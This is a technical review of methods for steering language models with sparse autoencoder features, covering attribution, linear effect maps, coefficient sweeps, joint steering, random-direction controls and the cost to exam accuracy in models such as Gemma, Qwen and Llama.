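*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* claims that similarity is related to steering effectiveness. Its first evidence is that highly ranked features, and a few low-ranked ones, tended to point in the same direction as linear probes trained to recognise the behaviour. But this relates similarity to a feature's rank, not to its measured effect, and the paper argues that rank is a poor guide to steering.

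A later experiment is more convincing because it varies only which features are added to the original ones. The researchers reduced toxic language in Gemma 2 2B and measured the percentage of nontoxic outputs.

| Ranking method | Usual top $k$ | Some features replaced at random | Some features replaced by neighbours (NIFS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffmean | 68.57 | 66.97 | 70.22 |
| SAIF | 66.46 | 65.63 | 67.65 |
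| STA | 69.10 | 64.05 | 70.14 |
| SpARE | 70.42 | 69.06 | 71.64 |

Neighbours did 2 to 6 points better than random features from the same pool, so similarity seems to be informative about steering. The gain over the usual selection was only 1 to 2 points. Across three tasks on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, NIFS raised all 24 average success rates, by a mean of about 1.4 points.

The largest gain, 4.5 points, was on toxicity in Llama 2 with Diffmean. The researchers report that using more features with this method could make Llama 2 produce meaningless text, which counts as non-toxic. The gain may still be real, because they used fewer features for the main result and a simple fluency score stayed about the same. Human readers could check whether the outputs still made sense.

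Similar directions also did not always have similar labels. A feature for frustration and anger had a neighbour for profanity with a cosine similarity of only 0.201, while a feature for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation at 0.442. The labels may be wrong, but a user shouldn't assume that the closest direction has the closest meaning.

NIFS doesn't show that any one of the added features steers well alone, because the researchers always steered with the whole group. Its results therefore support using neighbours to improve a vector, but not using similarity to predict the success rate of single features.

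### Testing predictors on a random sample

Researchers have already tried to predict stability across training runs for most of a dictionary. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*) tested which features reappear when an SAE is trained from a different seed. They included every feature that fired at least 100 times on their test text and reappeared with either all the other seeds or none of them. Crowding alone predicted reappearance with an AUROC of 0.816, and crowded features were more likely to reappear.

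Lim and colleagues expected the opposite. They suggest that crowded regions may represent concepts important enough for every training run to find. This would fit the view that crowding reflects something in the model. Steering results for crowded features would then be more likely to apply to a retrained SAE. But they did no steering, and they note that matching features may still have different causal roles.

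Two of their checks would also be useful in a steering study. They rotated the comparison dictionary at random, which kept its internal geometry but destroyed any match between features, and crowding then predicted no better than chance. They also applied a predictor built from six statistics of a Pythia model to GPT-2, where it ranked features worse than chance (0.414) until they rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range, which raised the score to 0.772.

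To test a predictor of steerability, researchers would draw features at random from the whole dictionary, record every prediction before steering any feature, and include the features that never respond when calculating the correlation. A useless predictor would produce correlations between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95 per cent of samples of 100 features, and between about −0.1 and 0.1 with 400 features. Several of the weaker correlations that Khan and colleagues report would therefore be hard to confirm with 100 features.

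They would also need a comparison with features chosen at random, because a selection rule that looks useful in one setting can do worse than random choice in another. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compared selected features with random active ones in multiple-choice question answering. Steering the selected features changed the model's preference between answers more than steering the random ones at two parts of the prompt, but less at a third (0.154 compared with 0.237).

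Refusal is a poor outcome to measure on a random sample of features. If only 2 per cent of a dictionary's features affected it, a sample of 400 would contain about eight of them, too few to rank. Sampling more heavily from features with promising scores would help, as long as the final estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. Another option is to measure the steering coefficient at which each feature changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. Paulo and colleagues already found such a coefficient for every feature in their intervention scoring, so comparing those values with neighbour density would require no more steering.

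An even easier first test could use the 2,600 features that Arad and colleagues drew at random from Gemma 2 2B. Because the dictionaries are public, anyone with the features' output scores could calculate each feature's neighbour density and compare the two within each layer. A correlation close to zero would suggest that density predicts steerability only after filtering, while a strong one would justify steering a random sample on real tasks.

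## Estimating effects for every feature with gradients and linear maps

Unlike neighbour density, attribution can help researchers find the few features that affect a behaviour such as refusal. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how a small change to each feature would alter one chosen output. This takes little more computation for a whole dictionary than for a single feature.

### From a gradient to an effect

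Let $F(x)$ be the chosen output as a function of the activation $x$, such as the log probability that the next token is "Paris". The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ lists how fast this output changes as each number in the activation increases. For a small coefficient $\alpha$, a first-order expansion gives

$$F(x + \alpha\, d_i) \approx F(x) + \alpha\, d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

The estimated effect of one unit of steering is the dot product of the feature's decoder direction and the gradient. Ablation moves the activation by $-f_i(x)$ along the same direction, so its estimated effect is $-f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$.

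The gradient is the same for every feature, so researchers run the model on a prompt and then need only one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. Multiplying the gradient by a matrix $D$, whose rows are the decoder directions, gives the effect per unit for every feature at once.

Take features 1 and 2 of the toy dictionary, with activations of 2 and 3, and add a feature 3 that is off and has the direction $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$. If the gradient is $(0.5, -0.4, 0.2)$, then

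$$D\,\nabla F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & -0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.4 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 \\ -0.08 \\ 0.62 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Feature | Activation | Estimated effect of steering with $\alpha = 0.1$ | Estimated effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.050 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.008 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.062 | 0 |

Feature 2 is the most active, but steering with it has the smallest effect. Feature 3 is already off, so ablating it does nothing, but steering with it raises the output more than steering with either of the other two.

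For a dictionary of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, the matrix product takes about 38 million multiplications per token, compared with about two billion for running the model. Khan and colleagues' design would need 13.1 million completions to cover this dictionary, whereas attribution on the same 100 prompts would need 100 backward passes. The two methods would measure slightly different things, because Khan and colleagues looked for refusals in finished answers, while a backward pass needs a fixed output, such as the log probability of "I cannot". A feature that makes the model refuse with different wording could have a low attribution.

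### Attribution, ablation and activation in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used attribution to find features that contribute to Claude's next word. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", they used the difference between the logits for "sad" and "happy" as the output. The top two features by attribution were one for needing to be alone and one for sadness. The most active features, excluding those that fire on the start-of-text marker, included ones for the word "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone", which explain much less about the answer.

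They then checked the estimates by ablating every active feature on their example prompts, one at a time. Attribution and the measured effect of ablation had a correlation of 0.8. This check took far more computation than the estimates, because each active feature at each token needs its own run of the model. With 300 active features per token, a prompt of 20 tokens would need 6,000 runs, compared with one backward pass for the estimates.

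The most detailed example used a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and compared the answers "Sacramento" and "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attribution, in a different order. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, so a researcher reading down a list sorted by activation would probably have stopped before reaching either.

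Templeton and colleagues also asked the model about the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team, for which the expected answer begins with "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features no longer did. Attribution and ablation therefore distinguished features relevant to answering the question from those only related to its subject.

Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked. With some other comparison words, both methods picked out features for trivia questions or geographical locations. These features may simply have been steering Claude towards naming a city. A feature's attribution thus applies to one prompt and one comparison, and changing "Albany" to another word can change which features rank highest. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues later traced such intermediate steps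 through a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original with more interpretable components.

### Why observing activations is not enough

Many researchers instead choose features by running a set of prompts and looking for activations that rise and fall with the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such observational evidence cannot in general determine the effect of an intervention.

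Suppose two prompts produce the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ and the outputs 1 and 3. The model might be computing $x_1$ or $x_1 + 5x_2$, since $x_2$ is zero on both prompts. Adding 1 to $x_2$ would leave the output unchanged in the first case and raise it by 5 in the second. We could replace the 5 with any other number without changing any correlation calculated from the two prompts. The gradient distinguishes these possibilities because it is computed using the model's weights.

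The argument is strongest when prompts are few. A large and varied set of prompts might move the activation in every direction, and the proof would then not rule out inferring the effect from observation. Guo and colleagues found that, for the median feature, more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a steering push lay outside the directions in which their prompts varied. Their small groups made a high figure likely, because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, which can vary in at most ten directions. Even a random push in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would have about 99.8 per cent of its length outside any given ten directions.

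A simple prediction from observed activations can be wrong even with unlimited prompts. Guo and colleagues studied a linear probe that regresses the output on how far the activation points along a feature's decoder direction. The probe's predicted change is its slope multiplied by the average size of a push. The difference between this prediction and the attribution is the sum of three parts, and the paper includes a small example of each.

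| Source of the gap | Activation on the prompts | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved response | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correlated directions | Two numbers that are always equal | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Varying edits | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

When the response is curved, the probe fits a straight line between prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. The line from $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$ has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both ends.

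If two directions $x_1$ and $x_2$ always move together, the probe's estimate for $x_1$ includes the effect of $x_2$. SAEs are prone to this error because splitting and absorption can spread one concept over several features that fire together. The same error occurs across tokens when a probe reads the activation at one token and the intervention changes it at another.

The remaining part arises with ablation, which removes more of a feature where it fires more strongly. If the model is also more sensitive to the feature there, multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity underestimates the effect's size. In the example, ablation has no effect on the prompt where the activation is 0. On the other prompt, the activation is 2 and the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect is −2, and the average over the two prompts is −1.

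In this last example, attribution overstates the size of the ablation effect. Setting the activation from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe's estimate is exactly right, but attribution's is twice as large. Attribution measures the effect of a small change in the activation, which can be a poor guide to the effect of a full ablation.

### Predicted and measured ablations

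Guo and colleagues tested whether this matters in real models, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, languages and birthplaces, finding antonyms, and doing simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure effects. The output was the log probability of the correct answer.

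In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method called FDFI, which scores how much each feature helps to predict the output, selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely.

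Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to have outperformed FDFI on the task. The example therefore shows that a high-ranking feature can have a small effect, but not how often this happens. The effects were much smaller on the other two prompts they tried, where ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462 and of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629.

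The main test covered more than 43,000 single-feature ablations. The table shows how often each method predicted the right direction of change, leaving out ablations that had no effect, and how well the predicted sizes correlated with the measured ones.

| Model | Right direction, gradient | Right direction, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
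| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe seems to do worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts zero change whenever the feature is off there.

They also fitted probes to activations averaged over the whole prompt. These predicted no change for at most 2 per cent of feature-task pairs. The direction of the predicted effect matched the attribution 84 per cent of the time in Llama, but only 46 to 66 per cent of the time in the other three models. So a better probe would have closed some of the gap in the table, but probably not most of it.

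The gradient's correlations of about 0.6 in the Gemma models are a reason for caution when using it to rank features. Knowing the direction of nearly every effect is useful, but it does not identify the features with the largest effects.

The tested features were also a small, selected part of each dictionary. Only features that fired at suitable rates on the task prompts were eligible, which left between 329 and 679 per model, or 0.5 to 2.8 per cent of the dictionary. FDFI then narrowed these to 756 combinations of feature and task. Attribution is accurate for every feature if the push is small enough, by the definition of a gradient. Its accuracy for rare features at the strengths people use remains an open question.

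### Attribution at larger coefficients

Guo and colleagues also tested how well the estimates hold as steering gets stronger. They pushed each activation both ways along the decoder direction and compared the difference in output with the attribution. With very small pushes, the two matched almost perfectly for all 380 combinations tested. This match mostly confirms that the gradients were correct, because the pushes changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1 per cent in the median case.

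Larger pushes are a more informative test. For the features that FDFI selected, the estimate was off by more than half in 4 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model, when the push equalled the feature's maximum activation. At five times the maximum, the share rose to 65 to 74 per cent.

The same decline appears when attribution is used to choose a feature. At least two candidate features were available in 28 combinations of model and task. The table shows how many times each method's top-ranked feature had the largest steering effect per unit. Choosing at random would succeed about 3.3 times out of 28.

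| Ranked by | Push of one standard deviation | Maximum activation | Twice the maximum | Five times the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

At five times the maximum, attribution was only slightly better than chance. Templeton and colleagues clamped features to three to ten times the maximum in their best-known demonstrations, so attribution on an unsteered prompt may be of little use for predicting which features would produce similar effects.

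The breakdown may come even sooner than we would expect from these numbers. Guo and colleagues measured each feature's maximum activation on their own short prompts, and a feature probably reaches higher values on the millions of tokens that Templeton and colleagues used. Comparing pushes in opposite directions also cancels some of the curvature, but a user steers in only one direction.

Part of the problem can come from the choice of output. Suppose each unit of steering adds exactly 1 to the log odds of a word whose probability is 1 per cent. The gradient of the probability is about 0.01 per unit, so the estimate for a coefficient of 5 is a probability of about 6 per cent, while the true result is 60 per cent. Using the log odds as the output would give the exact answer. But this helps only if the log odds change linearly with the coefficient, and effects can instead peak and then fall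 as it grows.

### Measuring effects in generated text

Attribution also works poorly for whole passages, because the model chooses each new word partly at random and then takes it as input. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) had earlier avoided this problem in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* by measuring the effects of steering on generated text and then fitting a linear map to predict them.

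To measure one steering vector, they added it at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and generated 896 continuations of 32 tokens. They fed this text back through the model and recorded the average activation of each feature in a Gemma Scope dictionary. Subtracting the averages for unsteered text gives the vector's effect on each of the 16,384 features. For example, a vector that makes the model write about weddings raises the average activations of features that fire on wedding text.

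Chalnev and colleagues did this for every feature in the dictionary, generating 896 continuations for each, or about 14.7 million in total. They used the results to examine individual features. They did not report rates for the whole dictionary, such as the share of features whose activation in the text rises when they are steered, though they could have calculated these exactly because they had steered every feature.

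Some of these show why such a rate would need careful interpretation. One feature fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it produced the digits of years, which usually come next. Another fires on the word "say" and promotes "hello". Both effects are sensible, although neither feature mainly promotes the text it fires on. The largest measured change for each was in a feature that fires on 45 per cent of tokens and has no clear meaning, so taking the biggest change as a feature's effect would often be unhelpful.

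Grouping features by effect also gave different results from grouping them by decoder direction. In an early experiment on the first Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues started from one wedding feature and searched for related ones. They found 11 features, including ones for ceremonies and venues, only by searching for similar effects, two only by searching for similar decoder directions, and five both ways. They judged by eye which features were related to weddings, but the result is another reason to doubt that features with close decoder directions have similar effects.

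### Fitting and using the linear map

The linear map predicts the effects $\hat{y}$ of any steering vector $v$:

$$\hat{y} = vM + b$$

The matrix $M$ has one column for each feature in the dictionary, and $b$ is the part of the effect that does not depend on the vector. Chalnev and colleagues trained the map on 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE at the same layer. They scaled each direction so that steering raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5, which kept the strengths roughly comparable.

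Once trained, the map can predict the effects of every decoder direction in a dictionary with one matrix product, as attribution can. But the map's slopes come from steering strong enough to change the text, and its outputs are features that appear in that text, so it may predict the results of practical steering better than attribution does.

Chalnev and colleagues judged the map by steering with it, which tests its predictions only indirectly. The larger SAE had about 65,000 features, and they did not train the map on roughly 15,000 of them. Comparing predicted and measured effects on those features would show whether the map could replace a complete sweep.

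To steer towards feature $j$, Chalnev and colleagues used column $M_j$, the direction with the largest predicted effect on that feature for its length. They also subtracted a vector based on $b$:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

They call this method SAE-Targeted Steering, or SAE-TS. They tested it on nine targets, including weddings, London, anger and writing in French. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the target and how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average of the best scores for each target.

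| Steering vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| Decoder direction of the feature | 0.129 | 0.218 |

The difference between SAE-TS and the decoder direction was greatest for London on the smaller model, where SAE-TS scored 0.538 and the decoder direction 0.006. The dictionary had a feature that recognised London, and steering at that layer could make the model write about London, but steering with the feature's own decoder direction did not. A count of failed decoder directions can therefore understate how useful a dictionary is for steering. SAE-TS was less dominant on the larger model, where it had the highest score for only four of the nine targets.

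Some of the advantage may come from the subtracted vector rather than the map's columns. Steering with that part alone raised the coherence score, at least at moderate strength. It also filled the text with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini may simply rate such text as more coherent. Subtracting the same vector in the other two methods would show how much of the gain comes from knowing each feature's effects.

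## Coefficients, joint steering and random controls

Chalnev and colleagues steered every feature in a dictionary, but even full coverage can mislead if each feature gets only one kind of run. A feature's effect can change with the coefficient and with the other features steered alongside it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested for both effects with a grid. Its columns are coefficients, and its rows are a single feature, several features together, and random directions that disturb the activation equally, so a researcher who checks a label with one steering run fills in only one cell.

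Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen worked mainly with the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. When asked open questions such as "what fascinates you?", it kept using words like "consciousness" and "existence". They ranked about 32,000 features at layer 20 by how much more strongly each fired on these answers than on other text, including recipes and car repair instructions. The Qwen features they studied in detail come from the top 50, so the results show what can go wrong with a single run but not how often it does.

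They scaled each decoder direction to a length of one, multiplied it by a coefficient, and added it at every token. The coefficients mostly ran from −1000 to 1000, while Qwen's activations had an average length of about 1,577.

### A disclaimer feature that removed disclaimers

One feature fires on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Qwen eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each question at every coefficient. For two comparison features, one labelled as being about humans creating art and the other about metaphysical questions, they counted texts with philosophical words instead.

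| Feature | What the percentage counts | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Texts with a disclaimer | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |
| Art | Texts with philosophical words | 0 | 9.7 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 91.7 |
| Metaphysics | Texts with philosophical words | 2.8 | 18.1 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 1.4 |

Turning up a feature for disclaimers should not remove them, but at a coefficient of 500 Qwen often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, telling the user that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". The sweep would have confirmed the label if it had used only −1000 and contradicted it if it had used only 1000.

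The art feature responds steadily to the coefficient, apart from a small drop at the top of the range. The metaphysics feature's percentage falls at both ends, as the disclaimer feature's does, but at a coefficient of 1000 the philosophical words disappeared because the text broke down. At that setting, 88.9 per cent of the texts were word loops or meaningless strings, so the fall does not count as a real switch, which requires text that still makes sense.

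By that standard, the disclaimer feature is only a partial success. At a coefficient of 500, just 12 of 96 answers had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner change of voice in Gemma 2 2B. When they turned a similar disclaimer feature down to −200, every answer was written mainly as "we", compared with 5.6 per cent without steering, and the text stayed fluent. This is weaker evidence against the label than the Qwen result, because the share of answers with disclaimers also fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, as the label would lead us to expect. Most answers still contained a disclaimer, so the new voice often accompanied the disclaimer instead of replacing it.

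A steering vector can also make a model worse at intermediate strengths but produce a new, stable behaviour at higher ones. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes this pattern for a vector for eagerness to use tools. Testing only one intermediate coefficient would have missed the new behaviour.

### Three features turned down together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen next combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. With any one of them at −500, Qwen still wrote normal recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. With all three at −500, it kept the layout of a recipe but replaced much of the content with invented codes. One recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed "Tomato Vc. 100+" as its main ingredient.

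Part of the difference is that the joint push is stronger. The length of the three directions added together depends on their cosine similarities, which are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110:

$$\lVert d_1 + d_2 + d_3 \rVert = \sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

A joint coefficient of −500 therefore moves the activation by about 955, nearly twice as far as one feature at −500. For a fairer comparison, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the philosophy feature alone at −1000. Invented codes appeared in 1 of 90 texts, compared with 7 of 72 under joint steering, and the two 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly. At −1000, each of the three features on its own also broke Qwen's explanation of a car engine.

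Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that Qwen needs at least some of the three features to write meaningful content. This doesn't follow from the experiment. They chose features that fire much less on recipes than on introspective answers, so Qwen may hardly use them when it writes a recipe. Subtracting 500 times each direction pushes the activation to a value it may never take on ordinary text. Ablating all three features while Qwen writes a recipe would be a better test.

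Ablation can also understate what a feature does. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour it was known to affect, probably because other features carried the same information. Other features can also make up for the loss of a larger group. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), GPT-2 was still correct on 98 per cent of prompts in a name-prediction task after 15 of its name features were ablated together.

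Testing every combination of features is impossible, so it would help if the effects of single features could predict their joint effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed different subsets of the 16 most active features on each prompt. They ranked the subsets by adding up single-feature effects, and across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the average correlation with the actual ranking was 0.978. Including the effects of pairs raised this to 0.996. In a steering experiment on the MMLU-Pro exam, the correlation was only 0.587 with single-feature effects and 0.779 with pairs. Single-feature results may therefore predict the effects of removing features together much better than the effects of steering them together.

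### Random directions of the same strength

Any steering as strong as the joint steering might make Qwen write invented codes. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with 50 random directions at a coefficient of −1000, which changed the length and direction of the activations about as much as the joint steering did.

| Steering | Texts with invented codes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.8–18.7% |
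| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.11–0.54% |

The true gap may be larger, because three of the six random texts contained only ordinary abbreviations or explanations in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The seven joint texts came from only three prompts, so they are less independent than the interval calculation requires. But the gap also appears with the recipe prompt alone, where 4 of 12 joint texts and 2 of 400 random ones contained codes.

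This control shows that the kind of damage depends on the direction, but not that the joint push did more damage overall. The detector registers only the type of code that the joint push produced, so it misses other failures. A standard check for broken text flagged 8.5 per cent of the texts from the random control and only 4.2 per cent of those from the joint push.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three features at the same strength, chosen because they fire on recipes and repair instructions. None of the 360 texts contained invented codes, but the standard check flagged 8.3 to 54.2 per cent of the texts as broken, depending on the set. So other groups of features can do more damage of a different kind.

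Random controls need to cover every coefficient in the sweep. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, averaged ten random vectors at each coefficient and found that their effects changed with the coefficient. Comparing a feature with random vectors at only one coefficient could therefore overstate or understate how much its effect differs from theirs.

### Replications on Gemma and Llama

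The table shows how often steering broke recipes and repair or engine explanations in the two replications, according to the standard check. The strength-matched column for Gemma uses a coefficient of 400, slightly stronger than the joint push of about 345.

| Model and joint coefficient | Joint | One feature, same coefficient | One feature, similar strength | Random, same strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
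| Gemma 2 2B, 200 | 58.3% | 0% | 38.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, −10 | 20.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

In the first two rows, steering with features did far more damage than steering with random directions. In both rows, the advantage of joint steering over a single feature shrank once the strengths were similar. On Llama, the joint and single-feature conditions had only 24 texts each, so the difference between 20.8 and 12.5 per cent could easily be chance.

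Of the three SAEs, only the Llama SAE was trained on the chat model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, so the damage from features in the second row cannot come from using an SAE trained on a different version of the model. However, they used only five random directions for each replication.

They also tried to predict which direction of joint steering would do the damage, turning the features up or turning them down. Their rule gave the right sign for only one of the three models, so a sweep needs both positive and negative coefficients.

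### Broken text that passes the checks

The standard check flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. A text that keeps repeating the same phrases can pass this check.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. If normal answers average 0.60 and steered answers average 0.21, the steered text has 35 per cent of normal diversity. The table compares the two measures.

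| Steering | Lexical diversity, relative to normal | Texts flagged by the standard check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disclaimer feature at 500 | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen, three features at 500 | 35% | 0% |
| Gemma, disclaimer feature at −200 | 98% | 0% |
| Llama, one feature at 10 | 109% | 0% |
| Qwen, one of the five other sets at −500 | 117% | 54.2% |

A sweep needs both the check and the diversity measure. The first four rows all get a perfect result on the check, although the Qwen texts have lost more than half their diversity. In the last row, diversity looks excellent, but more than half the texts are broken.

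Another common check is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. High perplexity can reveal nonsense, but the check can miss repetition, which is easy to predict. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), steering Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language produced repetitions of "singular and singularly", yet the perplexity was only 1.15 times the normal value. Scoring the same texts with a separate Llama model gave 1.13, so the low ratio wasn't caused by Qwen scoring its own output. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found the same low-perplexity repetition in other small models, such as "contentment contentment".

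A real change of style can raise perplexity, because the unsteered model assigns the text a low probability. A perplexity limit could then reject the texts that researchers are looking for and keep the repetitive ones.

Stricter repetition rules should catch more of these failures. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) set limits on repeated words, word pairs and four-word phrases. An LLM judge that grades fluency, like the one in AxBench, would probably detect repeated phrases too, but it requires running a model on every text.

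### Why the screen of 50 features found nothing

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen wanted to know how common switches like the disclaimer feature's are. They fixed a rule in advance and applied it to all 50 top-ranked Qwen features, using five coefficients, six prompts and eight texts per prompt, or 12,000 texts in total. A feature counted as a switch if, at some coefficient:

- its typical words were at least 30 percentage points less common than at their peak
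- the standard check flagged fewer than 10 per cent of texts
- the average log loss per token, the logarithm of perplexity, was less than twice the normal value

The rule flagged one feature, but its steered texts were strings such as "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", so the final count was zero. Another 11 features broke down, and 38 responded steadily or not at all.

This zero is weak evidence of how common switches are, because the rule could not detect even the disclaimer feature. That feature's typical words became more common at 500, rather than less common, and its log loss rose to 6.8 times the normal value. In a later search for any large change in vocabulary, reviewers rejected the ten strongest candidates as broken text.

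Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the Qwen result to the model's narrow range of safe coefficients, since its text was already repetitive at any coefficient that noticeably changed its style. The spacing of the coefficients may be another reason. Gemma already switched to "we" in 86.1 per cent of answers at a coefficient of −100, which is about 13 per cent of the average activation length. The weakest steering in the Qwen screen was 32 per cent by the same measure, so switches at weaker settings could have gone unnoticed.

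Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen selected the 50 features, only about 0.15 per cent of the dictionary, for their connection with introspection. Even a perfect rule for those features therefore wouldn't extend to the rest.

### The cost to exam performance

Steering can add mistakes even when the text stays fluent. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (February 2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues measured this effect for Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that chooses several SAE features and their strengths from a user's description of a behaviour.

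Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or misleading, on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They asked two Llama models to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini graded behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No instruction or steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
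| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No instruction or steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points and the larger model's by more than 13. The drop varied widely between behaviours. The smaller model's accuracy was 60.8 per cent when steered for concise answers and 24.7 per cent when steered for educational ones, about the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

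Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required tag. They also tested only Auto Steer's default strength. Anthropic had found a range of coefficients where steering barely affected exam scores, and the defaults may lie outside a similar range for Llama. Sprejer and colleagues did not test a random direction of equal strength, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the chosen features.

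Other methods can reduce accuracy less. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers SAE features in several layers, and on Llama 3.1 8B it reduced MMLU accuracy only from 67.2 to 64.1 per cent. But the methods changed different behaviours by different amounts, so the comparison doesn't show which is more efficient. Bhandari and Wade avoid this problem when comparing compressed models in *Steering Under Compression* (2026). They find the coefficient at which each model reaches the same behavioural effect, then measure accuracy at that coefficient.

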